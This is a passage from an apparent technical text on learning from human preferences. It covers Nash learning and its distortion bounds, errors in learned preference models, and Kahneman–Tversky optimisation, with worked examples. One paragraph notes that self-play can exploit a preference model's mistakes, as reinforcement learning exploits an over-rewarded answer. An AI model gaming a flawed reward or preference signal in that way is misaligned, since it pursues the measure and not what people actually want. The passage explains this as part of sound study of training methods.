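A Nash equilibrium reflects how strongly each person feels only through choice probabilities. In the earlier population, where 70% value X one unit above Y and 30% value Y five units above X, X wins 51.4% of comparisons. The equilibrium therefore always gives X, although Y has the higher average utility.

There is a limit to how bad this can get. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves. If everyone has the same inverse temperature λ and makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below Gölz and colleagues' earlier limit of

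(λ / 2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

They showed that Nash learning attains this limit, and the reason is fairly simple. On a scale from 0 to 1, let u be a person's utility for an answer from the equilibrium policy and v their utility for an answer from a rival. They choose the first answer with probability σ(λ(u − v)). The logistic curve's slope is at most λ/4, so if u is larger, this probability exceeds one half by at most (λ/4)(u − v). If v is larger, it falls below one half by at least k(v − u), where k = σ(λ) − ½, because the curve bends away from the straight line between its value at 0 and its value at −λ. Since k is at most λ/4, in both cases

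σ(λ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (λ/4) · u − k · v

After averaging over people and answers, the left side can't be negative, because no rival beats the equilibrium more than half the time. The average of v is therefore at most λ/(4k) times the average of u, and λ/(4k) equals the limit above.

In the 70/30 population, rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives λ = 5, which guarantees a distortion of at most 2.5. The actual distortion is within this guarantee at 2.1, because X has an average utility of 0.7 on the original scale and Y has 1.5. The population still loses more than half of the utility it could have had.

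RLHF's worst case can deteriorate sharply when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. The Nash guarantee still holds under this restriction if it also applies to the rival policies, because the proof uses only rivals within the permitted set. The guarantee also doesn't depend on which pairs people compared, as long as the developer knows the preference function. These are worst-case results, so RLHF may still achieve more utility than the Nash policy on a particular dataset. In the three-answer example, average utility could favour either A or B.

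The equilibrium without a penalty also handles near-duplicates well. If a developer adds copies of B, B and its copies share the probability B would have had alone, and the other answers' probabilities stay the same. With a penalty, copies can still change the result, because they change how much of the reference policy's probability goes to that kind of answer.

### Errors in the learned preference function

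Developers have to learn the preference function. Munos and colleagues fit a network that reads two answers together and predicts how often people will choose one over the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction for each compared pair equals the true choice rate, however often people compared that pair. A Bradley–Terry fit lacks this property when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Munos and colleagues add that a developer can keep the same preference model and extend it as new data arrive, but may need to relearn a reward model when the policy changes.

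This flexibility is a disadvantage when data is limited, because a preference model without scores can't use "A beats B" and "B beats C" to work out how A compares with C. It has to rely on similarities between texts instead. Its predictions may also be inconsistent when the answers change places. The theory requires the two probabilities for a pair to add up to 1, which a developer can ensure by averaging the predictions for both orders. Preference models are also slower to use. Scoring eight answers takes eight calls to a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 calls to a preference model, or 56 in both orders.

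Small errors in the predicted win rates can change the equilibrium a lot. Suppose the learned model gets two of the three rates right in the three-answer example but predicts that A beats C 48% of the time instead of 55%. The equilibrium changes from always A to a mixture of 77% A, 4% B and 19% C. A beats this mixture only 51% of the time, so the loss in win rate is small. In general, if no predicted probability is off by more than e, no rival can beat the learned equilibrium with probability above ½ + e. But win rates may not capture everything that the people who receive C care about.

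That bound requires the preference model's errors to be small on every pair of answers, including pairs that people never compared. If the model wrongly predicts that some rare, bad answer beats everything, self-play will learn to give that answer every time, just as reinforcement learning exploits an answer whose reward is too high. A learned preference model can therefore still be exploited through its mistakes, although Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could help avoid this.

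Even a perfect preference model does not correct a bias in people's choices. Suppose A is better than B by 0.4, but people give B a bonus of 0.5 for sounding confident. They then choose B 52% of the time, and the equilibrium without a penalty always gives B. A strong penalty would keep the policy close to the reference policy, but it would do the same if B really were better.

### Judging answers one at a time

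Comparisons also don't record whether either answer was any good. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from judgements of single answers, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO maximises a value function rather than the likelihood of people's preferences. The function is based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

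The loss for each judged answer is w · (1 − h), where h is σ(r − z) if people liked the answer and σ(z − r) if they disliked it. Here r is β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], and the reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers. The weight w can be larger for disliked answers, in line with the finding that losses matter more to people than equal gains.

KTO avoids assuming how people compare answers, but it does assume that they value answers roughly as prospect theory describes. Kahneman and Tversky developed that theory to explain choices between gambles, mostly for money, and a thumbs up for a chatbot's answer may not reflect value in the same way. KTO also replaces their original value function with a logistic curve.

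The shape of the curve affects how KTO handles disagreement. Suppose 51% of people like an answer and 49% dislike it, with equal weights. The average loss is then proportional to

0.51 − 0.02 · σ(r − z)

With z held fixed, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the answer as likely as possible, as if everyone had liked it. If dislikes count twice as much as likes, more than two thirds of people must like the answer for this to happen. The choice of w therefore sets how large a majority an answer needs, and the labels don't determine what w should be.

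The curve also means that KTO learns little from a label that conflicts sharply with the policy, whether the label is right or wrong. If r is 4 below z for an answer that people liked, the slope of the loss is only 0.018w, compared with 0.25w when r equals z. DPO's loss has a slope of 0.98 when r is 4 lower for the answer people preferred than for the one they rejected.

Single judgements are easier to collect, since many products already have a thumbs-up button, but they omit some information that comparisons provide. If everyone likes two answers, KTO's data doesn't show which one they like more. An annotator's strictness also cancels out when the same person compares two answers, but not when people judge answers one at a time. If stricter annotators judge more of the long answers, the policy will learn to avoid long answers even if nobody minds their length.
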